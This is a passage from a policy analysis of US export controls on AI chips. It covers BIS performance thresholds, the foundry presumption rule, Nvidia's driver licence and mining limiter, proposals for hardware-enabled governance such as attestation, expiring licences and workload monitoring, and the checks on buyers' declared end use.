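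Performance thresholds can work even when chipmakers redesign their products to fit under them, because a redesigned chip may be worse at the work that concerns the regulator. The A800 was a failure for BIS because Nvidia had reduced something that buyers could largely do without. The H20 was a partial success. Matching the arithmetic of one H100 takes nearly seven H20s, and so nearly seven times as much silicon, which is a heavy burden for training. The burden was much lighter for answering users, but that work is now part of training too, since developers improve models by having them generate and grade very large numbers of answers. But BIS has to keep revising what it measures, and each revision has come a year or more after the product that made it necessary.

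### The presumption against unknown designers

TPP and density also depend on figures from the chip's designer. This matters a lot when a little-known company orders a chip from a foundry and describes it as slow, though it hardly matters for Nvidia, because thousands of customers test its products. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, TSMC, the largest foundry, made chips for the Chinese company Sophgo that turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote in an August 2026 letter that Sophgo was Huawei's front company and that Huawei had obtained millions of dies this way.

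In 2023, BIS issued guidance telling foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors combined with high-bandwidth memory as a sign that a product probably needed a licence, whatever the customer said. BIS later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its limits, and the guidance did not help foundries check what customers said about those chips.

The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 reversed the burden of proof by presuming that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The presumption applies to logic chips made with non-planar transistors or at the 16/14-nanometre node or finer, which include a great many chips for phones, cars and networks. It has to cover purpose as well as speed, because the exporter could otherwise call the chip a gaming product and invoke Note 2. Unless someone rebuts the presumption, the exporter needs a licence to ship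 the chip anywhere in the world. The presumption binds only foundries and packagers, so later sellers classify the chip in the ordinary way.

One of the three ways to rebut the presumption is a data sheet from an approved or authorised designer. BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Sony and Tesla. An authorised designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, and has no base or parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter with the names and quantities of the chips. The foundry also fills in a vetting form, with questions such as whether the customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

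Authorised IC designer status is temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to limit it, starting on 13 April 2026, to designers that had applied for full approval, and to let it lapse 180 days after they applied. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to 31 December 2026, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications.

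The other two ways depend on the transistor count. BIS's first list of approved packagers had 24 names, and a foundry that does its own packaging must do it outside China, Macau and the other embargoed countries. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises from 30 billion transistors to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 on. The text gives no higher figure for 2028, presumably by oversight. In 2026, the limit is therefore still the same with or without such memory.

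A die of 250 square millimetres, made on a process that allows 100 million transistors per square millimetre, is counted as having 25 billion transistors, which is its area multiplied by the density. BIS accepts that the true number may be much lower, because no designer fills a die completely. In borderline cases the exporter may run standard software on the design file to get a better estimate.

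### Is this a sounder label?

BIS chose the process node and the transistor count because someone other than the designer can check them, which makes them more reliable than figures on an unknown designer's data sheet. Foundries and packagers have a reason to favour the designer, who pays them, but there are few of them, and each would risk far more than one order by signing a false statement.

A transistor count is easier to check than TPP, but it is a worse measure of what a chip can do. It can overstate performance. The H20 has about 80 billion transistors, the same number as the H100, because it uses the same die with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. A count can also understate performance. Google says its TPU v4, an AI chip from 2020, has about 22 billion transistors, well below the limit. Yet the chip performs 275 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP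 of 4,400. Its die is under 600 square millimetres, so its performance density is at least 7.3 and it belongs under paragraph .a. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of general-purpose designs, but 22 billion transistors can deliver high AI performance if most of the die is devoted to AI arithmetic. The simple multiplication would probably have put the TPU over the limit, while the more exact estimate would have put it under.

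Industry's complaints were mostly practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) points out that a foundry needs the packager's attestation before it ships the wafer, when the packaged chip doesn't exist yet, so the packager can only attest to a plan. This is the most damaging complaint, because the rule's main attraction is that someone has looked at the finished product. The association also asks whether to count "dummy" transistors, which serve only to keep the surface even during manufacture. It objects that the rule covers prototypes made a few hundred at a time and small chips that nobody would use for AI training, and requests an exemption for chips with fewer than ten billion transistors.

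Most chips never undergo this kind of check. BIS wrote that the home countries of authorised designers account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, and that most designers could therefore proceed without a licence. They do so on the basis of their own data sheets. BIS has vetted the approved designers and at least knows where the authorised ones are based, but the seller still states the chip's speed. Transistor counts from another party are mainly for designers who are neither approved nor authorised. The January 2026 rule on H200-class exports to China comes closer to outside measurement, because it requires the chip's performance to be independently tested in the United States.

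It is unclear how firmly BIS has applied the foundry rule. Tom's Hardware probably confused it with the AI Diffusion Rule when reporting that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the foundry rule. Miller & Chevalier distinguish the two and state that the foundry rule remains in effect, and BIS is unlikely to have extended a deadline in April 2026 under a rule it had abandoned. But Moolenaar complained in his letter that the announcement had left foundries' duties ambiguous, which suggests that journalists were not the only ones in doubt.

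In November 2026 BIS kept the presumption but stopped some designers that had relied on a transistor count from using one to rebut it. 이 (2026) describes the change in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in the South Korean Electronic Times. A count from the foundry or an approved packager no longer rebuts the presumption if the designer is in China, Russia or another country of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those countries. The only remaining route is through approved or authorised designers. A company with its headquarters in one of the five newly added countries apparently can't be authorised, so it needs BIS's approval or a licence.

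According to 이, the purpose is to stop Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia from dividing a design into chips below the limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The transistor count does little against this tactic because, even when it is accurate for every package, it may not show how many packages one buyer will connect. The burden falls on small, honest designers in the same countries, which had used the count because they lacked approved status. A Singapore start-up with a five-billion-transistor chip now has to satisfy BIS about who it is, even if a BIS-approved packager has counted the transistors.

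## The case for building limits on use into the product

A chip's data sheet and transistor count describe it before the user receives it, but they don't stop the user from later putting a gaming card in a data centre. Some people therefore want limits built into the product, so that an unintended use breaches a contract, runs badly or fails altogether. Vendors were imposing such limits for commercial reasons years before governments controlled AI chips, and their experience is the best evidence of how well the limits work.

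### The driver licence

The weakest way to limit use is by contract. An Nvidia card needs Nvidia's driver to run at close to full speed, and Nvidia licenses the driver instead of selling it. The current agreement, NVIDIA's *Driver License Agreement* (2025), states that the software for the company's consumer cards, GeForce and Titan, "is not licensed for datacenter deployment". Users may run the software only on cards they own, and they may not offer commercial hosting with it unless the agreement expressly allows it. A user who breaks any term automatically loses the licence and must destroy all copies. Users also agree to give Nvidia the information it reasonably requests to verify their compliance.

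Nvidia added the data-centre clause around the end of 2017. The Japanese hosting company Sakura Internet dated the change to 30 November, but The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) found a cached copy of the licence from 31 December without the clause, so Nvidia may have updated its web pages at different times. The older GeForce licence made an exception for "blockchain processing", which includes cryptocurrency mining, but the current one does not. The older licence also states that it doesn't cover Nvidia's sale of the hardware. The restriction therefore applies to the driver, and an owner can resell the card to anyone.

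Nvidia told The Register that it had never designed its gaming cards for the heat and round-the-clock operation of a data centre. It also had a large price gap to protect, since its top gaming card cost 699 dollars and its newest data-centre card more than 9,000. Nvidia said it did not intend to prohibit research and non-commercial uses below data-centre scale. When The Register asked what counted as a data centre, a spokesperson said there were many types, typically larger installations, often in racks of servers, that give many users access to always-on GPUs. Note 2 in the US control list depends on the same loosely defined term.

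The clearest known case of enforcement came within weeks of the change and involved Sakura, which rented out servers with Titan X cards. According to a machine-translated statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Forbids GeForce Driver Deployment in Data Centers* (2017), Nvidia wrote to Sakura that downloading the new driver to these servers infringed Nvidia's copyright. Sakura consulted experts and stopped offering the servers to new customers, but continued to rent out servers with Nvidia's data-centre cards.

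Other hosts rented out GeForce cards openly. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone building a cloud start-up named two and noted that one advertised its membership of Nvidia's start-up programme. The respondent confirmed that such use violates the licence, except for blockchain work, but did not mention either host.

Only Nvidia can enforce the clause, which weakens it as a control on who gets computing power, because Nvidia's aim is different from a regulator's. The company told The Register that it would deal with unlicensed users case by case and that they should contact its enterprise sales team. The obvious settlement is for the customer to buy data-centre cards, but a Chinese company that cannot lawfully import those cards can't do this. Nvidia would lose that customer by enforcing the clause and gain nothing. IAPS recommends that vendors also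 void the warranty and refuse support and software updates when they suspect that someone is running consumer cards in a data centre. These measures would hurt the user more than a letter would, but the vendor would still have to find out where the cards are.

### Keeping the two classes of product apart

The licence clause replaced a technical limit that had stopped working. bit-tech's *Nvidia clamps down on GeForce use in data centres* (2018) explains that Nvidia had for years reduced the double-precision (64-bit) speed of its gaming cards. Many scientific simulations need double precision and games do not, so the limit pushed laboratories towards its expensive data-centre cards without affecting gamers. By The Register's figures, the GTX 1080 Ti gaming card could perform 0.355 trillion double-precision operations per second, about a twentieth of the V100 data-centre card's speed. Then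 customers began putting GeForce cards in data centres for newer kinds of work, such as machine learning, that can use lower precision. Nvidia could not slow lower-precision arithmetic without also slowing games.

A technical limit on use works only as long as the unintended use needs something the intended use doesn't. For AI, the best candidate is the link between chips, because a gamer needs one card and a developer of large models needs thousands that exchange data constantly. Nvidia's RTX 3090 of 2020 had a connector that joined two cards directly. The RTX 4090 of 2022 has no such connector, so its cards have to communicate through the computer's ordinary expansion slots. Memory is another candidate, since large models need more of it than games do. Cooling and card size also matter, because a big gaming card takes up three or more slots and its fans need open space that a tightly packed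 server doesn't have.

Vendors have a strong motive to maintain these differences. IAPS estimated in 2024 that high-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. If consumer GPUs were a good substitute, few companies would buy data-centre GPUs. A regulator can therefore get a good deal of separation between the two without requiring it.

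The motive depends on the vendor being free to sell both products. IAPS warns that it could reverse if consumer GPUs become the only way for GPU makers to earn money from China's AI market, and tighter controls on data-centre chips make that more likely. Some of the differences, namely memory and card shape, are also in the circuit board rather than the chip, and Chinese workshops reportedly rebuild gaming cards to change both.

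### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 Nvidia tried to block the use of its gaming cards for mining ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network. Miners earned ether by repeating a fixed calculation, which graphics cards did well. The number of attempts per second is called the hash rate. There was a general shortage of chips, and miners were buying cards that gamers wanted.

In February 2021, Nvidia announced that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50 per cent (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*). Nvidia would also sell miners a separate Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), with no display outputs and with lower peak voltage and frequency. It promised that these cards would not reduce the supply of gaming cards, because they used chips that did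 not meet the GeForce specification.

The driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticated one another so that users could not simply remove the mining limiter, Nvidia's spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo said in a reply reported in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. Nvidia did not limit cards it had already sold, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*. In May 2021 it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, as Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* describes. It marked these cards "Lite Hash Rate", an intended-use label backed by a technical limit.

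The mining cards were poor value next to a gaming card without a limiter. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* lists the fastest of them, the 90HX, at 86 million hashes per second for 320 watts, or 0.27 million per watt. A tuned RTX 3080 reached 98 million for 224 watts, or 0.44 million per watt. Halving the RTX 3080's hash rate at the same power would reduce that to 0.22 million, just below the mining card. Without the limiter, miners had little reason to choose Nvidia's mining card unless it was very cheap.

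The limit on the RTX 3060 held for about three weeks, until Nvidia mistakenly published a test driver in March 2021 that removed it in some configurations. The limit lasted longer on the other cards, but miners recovered part of the lost speed during 2021 and nearly all of it by May 2022. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022.

The limiter's effect on supply is hard to isolate. Gaming cards remained scarce through 2021 and sold well above their list prices, even after Nvidia extended the limit to most of the range. Prices fell in the first half of 2022, as ether lost value and miners were bypassing the last of the limiter's restrictions, which suggests that mining profits mattered more than the limiter. Demand for the mining cards also faded quickly, with Nvidia's revenue from them falling from $266 million in the quarter to July 2021 to $24 million two quarters later.

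This record is discouraging because Ethereum mining should have been easier to restrict than AI training. Ethereum's algorithm was public, fixed and useless for games, whereas AI training has no single algorithm and relies on the same kind of arithmetic as the neural networks that sharpen the picture in modern games. The attackers were also miners earning a modest daily sum from each card, while a state or a large company would have far more money and expertise. Still, even a limit that can be bypassed makes the restricted use somewhat slower and more expensive, and a regulator may value a year's delay more than a gamer does.

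What Nvidia considered the intended use also changed. Its 2017 licence allowed gaming cards in data centres only for blockchain work, so Nvidia could keep selling them to miners, as bit-tech noted. Less than four years later, Nvidia was throttling the most popular form of that work. A limit that a vendor builds for its own reasons will change with the vendor's market and will only sometimes address what concerns the regulator.

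### Four proposals for AI chips

Newer proposals would place the limit in the chip's security hardware and let a regulator decide how it applies. Two American reports of January 2024 started much of this work. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, directly addressed BIS's October 2023 question about exemptions. According to its subtitle, it offers technical solutions to exempt items that would otherwise fall under 3A090. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), points out that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, which are used to stop unauthorised apps on phones and cheating in online games.

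*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built.

| Proposal | Ansari's rating | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Signed device identity | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D to withstand a hostile state | Works if the maker installed a key at the factory, as on the H100 |
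| Licences that expire | Requires R&D for secure versions | Possible on some chips through new firmware, if the owner installs it |
| Caps on linked chips | Speculative | Current chips have no such cap |
| Workload records | Requires R&D | Mainly for new chips; added hardware might cover some existing servers |

**Signed device identity** is the basis for the other three. The H100 already supports attestation, using keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture, and checks at start-up that its firmware has a valid signature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a similar practice at the chipmaker Infineon, which installs a key at the factory so that a customer can confirm a chip's origin even if the paperwork is missing. Before the customer takes control of the chip's security, a memory check shows whether anyone has added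 anything along the way.

An attestation can't prove who owns a chip, and a diverted chip's signature would be just as valid as one from a chip in its declared data centre, so some proposals add location verification. The attestation is also reliable only if nobody has extracted the signing key. CNAS warns that makers do not usually design commercial versions of the technology to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

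Attestation can also cover software. A trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, lets a developer show which program ran there without revealing its data. Ansari considers current versions better suited to checks on a single GPU than to training runs that use hundreds or thousands.

**An expiring licence** turns permission to use a chip into something that the holder has to renew. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), by James Petrie, sets out a version that works without an internet connection:

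1. The chip starts up and verifies its firmware.
2. It looks in its own memory for an unused licence, a message that the regulator has signed with a private key and that grants this chip a certain amount of computation.
3. It runs normally and subtracts from the allowance as its clock ticks.
4. When the allowance runs out, it needs another licence.

Ansari describes the RAND version as cutting an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. The commercial principle is familiar, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

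*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), also by Petrie, accepts that sophisticated physical attacks could defeat a firmware version by targeting a single point of failure. It proposes building thousands of small security blocks into future chips, each of which would check the licence and control an essential part of the circuit, so that an attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion.

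A valid licence proves only that the regulator approved this chip for a given amount of work. The regulator still needs other evidence to decide whom to approve, because the chip doesn't verify the holder's stated plans. The advantage is that licences expire, so if BIS learns that a buyer has diverted its chips, it can stop renewing that buyer's licences. For chips in the field, CNAS suggests adding an early version of this licensing by firmware update when they are exported to places with a high risk of diversion. This is much less useful for chips that have already been diverted, since their holders have good reason to refuse the update.

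*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (Aidan O'Gara and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies could also use such mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Nvidia could in principle use one to enforce its data-centre clause, which is now the weakest limit on use and would become one of the strongest. But many buyers would see the mechanism as a remote off-switch controlled by a foreign company.

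**A cap on linked chips** comes closest to matching the difference between how a gamer and a data centre use chips. BIS raised the idea of limiting a chip to less than 1 gigabyte per second of communication with anything outside a pre-authorised group. RAND's version, the "Fixed Set", allows fast links within a chosen group of chips and only slow ones beyond it. If the chips training a 70-billion-parameter model have to exchange two bytes per parameter at every training step, moving those 140 gigabytes takes well under a second at the H100's full link speed and more than two minutes at 1 gigabyte per second.

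*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) shows that an owner could use the same records to prove that its chips sit in small clusters with little bandwidth between them, and so earn an exemption from closer checks. A data-centre operator could use them to prove that all the chips it bought are still connected to one another, and therefore that none have gone elsewhere.

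A speed cap does not restrict what a small cluster computes, and developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training while still allowing legitimate supercomputing, so a regulator would have to guess where to set it.

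**Workload records** are the most ambitious proposal. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, smaller "guarantee processor". Everything going to and from the chip passes through the guarantee processor, which writes a signed receipt for each piece of work, showing which data went in, what the chip did and how much computation it took. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the signing key. Other guarantee processors can add receipts together. If three devices contributed computation to a model, for example, a combined receipt can show that the total was below a legal limit without revealing the model, the data or the exact figure.

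Receipts can also help show that something did not happen. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart call this "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and so 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 6.9 million of them, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a prohibited training run that needs a million. A verifier could test the records by rerunning some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. The argument fails if the operator has chips elsewhere that the verifier doesn't know about.

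Receipts don't reveal purpose either. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for weaknesses in a computer system, which would look the same at the chip level whether the user meant to fix or exploit them.

Workload records would also take a long time to arrive. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate hardware security, and Ansari adds about four more years before enough chips have it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore also consider versions that use new firmware or hardware added to existing machines, such as a modified network card. These would be quicker to deploy, though probably easier to defeat. Ansari thinks chips need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves detectable traces, which is the standard nuclear inspectors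 work to, but this would require inspectors to check the chips.

### Reading the workload from outside

Two studies from 2026 avoid the long wait for new chips by measuring the electricity a GPU draws. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Training is recognisable mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the model's parameters at the end of each step.

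The researchers chose an outside probe because the operator controls the software that reads the GPU's own sensors, and can forge or replay the readings. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It caught at least 99 per cent of three of the disguises, but only between 48 and 88 per cent of the fourth. Adding another rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

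*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from the operator's declaration. The verifier records the current while the GPU does the declared work, then raises an alarm whenever later readings look different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a real system would need to combine or filter them.

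The method depends on an accurate reference recording. When Kimpson left the GPU's idle state out of the recording, the monitor raised an alarm for almost all of the GPU's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But if the operator hides training in the recording, the monitor can miss such training without any warning. The verifier can expose some of these failures by running a job it knows is training and checking that the alarm goes off.

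Outside measurement could cover chips that vendors have already sold, but only where the owner lets a verifier install and protect a probe. It can therefore help a cooperative data centre back up its declaration, but is of little use against a smuggler. Each study tested a single GPU, so neither shows that the method works on a cluster.

### What a "for data-centre use" mark would certify

A maker could use existing technology to give a chip a trustworthy data-centre mark by including the product class in the signed certificate for the chip's identity key. Anyone who could power up the chip could check this designation, and a reseller could not alter it. The mark would certify that the maker had assigned that individual chip to the data-centre class and that its firmware was genuine, but not that the chip was in a data centre or what anyone was using it for.

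Such a mark would solve a minor problem. Chips labelled for data-centre use are treated more strictly under 3A090, so hardly anyone has a reason to fake that label. The incentive is to fake the label "not for data-centre use". A signed certificate would stop a smuggler from passing off an H100 as a gaming card wherever customs officers tested the chips. It would not stop someone from installing a genuine gaming card in a data centre, because the certificate would still be accurate.

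For that, the mark would have to certify that a card cannot do something, such as communicate quickly with more than a few others. Petrie and colleagues propose a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale users. Applied to gaming cards, this rule would give Note 2 a technical criterion related to how easily buyers can combine cards, which TPP and performance density do not measure. But Ansari rates this kind of limit as least ready, and the mining limiter shows how quickly a limit on a mass-market card can fail. CNAS would prefer chip firms to make their consumer and data-centre designs more different, and sees a role for limited mechanisms on consumer GPUs only if governments start to control exports of those GPUs. Either change would apply only to future products, not to the millions of gaming cards that people already own.

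## The case for holding buyers to a declared use

Designations, performance thresholds and technical limits all describe the chip, but two buyers with opposite plans can own identical chips. Some people conclude that use depends on the buyer, so the buyer should declare it and the seller should have to check the declaration before shipping.

The seller is well placed to check a buyer's declared use. A company that supplies servers worth tens of millions of dollars negotiates with the buyer for months, needs a delivery address and often sends engineers to install the machines, while an official reviewing a licence application sees only the file. But the seller also has a financial reason to believe the buyer, so US law is meant to penalise sellers who do so too easily.

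### What the buyer signs

An end-use statement is a signed document in which the buyer's side says what will happen to the goods. US rules distinguish the purchaser, who agrees to buy them, from the ultimate consignee, who receives them abroad, and the end user, who uses them. One company can be all three. The purchaser and the ultimate consignee both sign the standard form for licence applications. They state whether they will use the goods themselves, build them into something else or resell them, and they promise not to pass them on in breach of US rules.

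BIS issued more specific guidance for AI chips in May 2025, and the law firm Crowell & Moring reproduced its checklists. The seller should obtain a certification that names every party and the intended use, and the customer should also certify that it will not pass the chips on for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies when the seller knows that a cloud provider will train AI models for companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, if the training may support such uses. The seller should ask the data centre for a separate written statement that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site can run the servers.

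The data centre's statement is probably the more useful of the two. A seller can't test a promise about military use, but it can check at signing whether the site has enough power, cooling and floor space. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so an order for 500 servers needs around 5 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer has leased a room with 1 megawatt, most of the servers are going somewhere else. BIS considers it best practice for suppliers to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It also wants extra scrutiny of data centres with 10 megawatts or more, enough for roughly 7,000 H100s. A visit shows only that the chips could run at the declared site, and an owner with plenty of power can still resell them.

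### What a seller has to know

Many US controls on the use of a product apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The Export Administration Regulations, which contain BIS's rules, define knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded facts or wilfully avoided learning them. A distributor that tells its staff not to ask where 2,000 servers are going may therefore be legally treated as knowing their destination.

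The regulations do not oblige a seller to investigate every customer. Without a warning sign or a specific rule to the contrary, it may rely on what the customer has stated. A warning sign, which BIS calls a red flag, creates a duty to inquire. If the seller can't find an innocent explanation, it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. The May 2025 guidance added eleven red flags for AI chips, most of which fall under these headings:

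| Subject | Red flags |
|---|---|
| History | The customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, or its orders have risen sharply since |
| Address | Nobody will say where the chips will be installed; the end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company; a large order is going to a private home |
| Identity | The company has almost no online presence; it will not disclose its headquarters or parent; its address resembles that of a party on a US restricted list |
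| Line of business | The consignee is a freight forwarder, a mail centre or a retailer outside electronics |
| Capacity | The data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling or space |
| Tenants | A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not based in China |

Some of these signs are much more useful than others. The controls began in October 2022, so a company that suddenly started buying after that might exist to evade them, but the same test also flags every honest AI start-up founded since. A smuggler can fix a thin website in an afternoon, but building or leasing several megawatts of data-centre capacity is far more expensive, so the capacity test is the hardest to cheat.

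BIS also listed seven steps it expects sellers to take with all new customers and cloud providers, whether or not there is a red flag. They include checking when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. The steps are guidance, not regulation, but Crowell & Moring warn that BIS could treat a failure to follow them as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. A seller that asks nothing can therefore no longer rely much on having seen no red flags.

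Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that most export controls carry strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing or intending it. If a chip needs a licence because of its destination, a seller that ships it without one has broken the law even if the buyer lied about the address. If the licence depends on the use, however, the seller's knowledge is part of the offence. A data-centre operator also commits a violation if it knowingly buys GPUs that were exported without the necessary licence, even if the GPUs were already abroad. The firm therefore advises operators to check everyone in the chain of custody.

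### Approving a data centre in advance

Checking every order separately is slow, and a large data centre may place dozens. In October 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* extended an existing scheme for trusted foreign buyers to data centres in specified countries. Once a committee of US agencies had approved a data centre, exporters could send it AI chips and other controlled equipment without a licence for each shipment.

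The applicant had to disclose much more than an ordinary buyer does, including its ownership, its current and prospective customers, its physical and computer security, its main suppliers and its procedures for complying with export rules. It also had to accept visits by US officials and report regularly after approval. The declaration was therefore an ongoing account of a site and its tenants, which officials could compare with what they found there. An operator that depends on its status for future deliveries also has more reason to stay honest than one waiting for a single shipment.

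In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025) split the programme into a universal status, for companies that build in many countries, and a national one. In August 2026, CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still required a holder of the universal status to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. A holder based in a close US ally could keep no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside a specified group of countries. For some other shipments, according to a summary on JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside a list of 18 allied destinations, even by renting them out. Above a cumulative TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first shipment.

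BIS most likely removed the universal and national categories when it abolished most of the unenforced Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Neither its summary of the changes nor Morrison Foerster's mentions whether the 2024 programme has returned. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says the government has applied many of that programme's customer-screening requirements country by country or deal by deal. These terms can suit a particular case better than a general programme, but outsiders can't easily compare them, and operators can't prepare for terms they haven't seen.

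### H200s for China, on conditions

The most detailed declaration in the current rules is for sales to China. BIS requires it under the January 2026 policy of case-by-case review, which sets limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 is well within both, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS names, is just under the TPP limit at about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, from the next generation, exceeds both limits. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued in a BIS statement that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

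The applicant has to provide certifications or evidence on three subjects.

Exports must not delay orders from customers in the United States or take foundry capacity away from them. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half the total the applicant has shipped to American customers. An applicant that has shipped a million H200s to American customers can ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The allowance stops growing once American buyers move on to a newer chip.

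The chips must not be for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and no military user or blacklisted company may have remote access to them. The applicant must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens its customers. It must also list any intended remote users located in, or belonging to companies based in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. If the buyer rents the chips out, the applicant must verify that neither the buyer nor its tenants will transfer the weights (the numbers that make up the finished model) of any model trained on the chips to anyone the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

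A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no stake in the deal, must test the chips there before export. It chooses a sample from each batch and confirms the TPP, memory and link speed.

Only the last of these involves a measurement by an outsider. The facts about users reach BIS from the Chinese buyer through an American seller, and both want the sale. BIS promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, but by whatever methods it considers appropriate. The condition on model weights is the least credible. Weights are a file that anyone can copy, and many of the leading Chinese developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would forbid a tenant to publish weights without BIS's permission. It would be easy to detect a public release but not a private copy for an army laboratory.

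The policy also applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial if a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, wants the same H200s, or if the chips would enter China from a third country. This limit seems intended to keep every approved chip on one route, where a laboratory can test it. A government worried only about who uses the chips would have little reason to favour a parent company in China over its subsidiary abroad.

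### Section 744.24, step by step

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid all these declarations by renting chips abroad. The May 2025 guidance had covered such rentals only where the seller knew that the training might support weapons or military intelligence, which it seldom would. The remote-access rule, section 744.24 of the regulations, replaces that question about purpose with questions about who the customers are and how much computing power they get. An exporter works through it roughly as follows, according to Morrison Foerster:

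1. It checks whether the product is covered. Chips in 3A090 and computers that contain them are, but separately sold high-bandwidth memory is not.
2. It asks whether the product will go into a data centre that provides computing power to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.
3. It adds up the TPP available to those companies. If the data centre is linked to others, meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, it adds up the TPP across all of them.
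4. If it knows that the total will exceed 12 million, it needs a licence, which BIS considers case by case.

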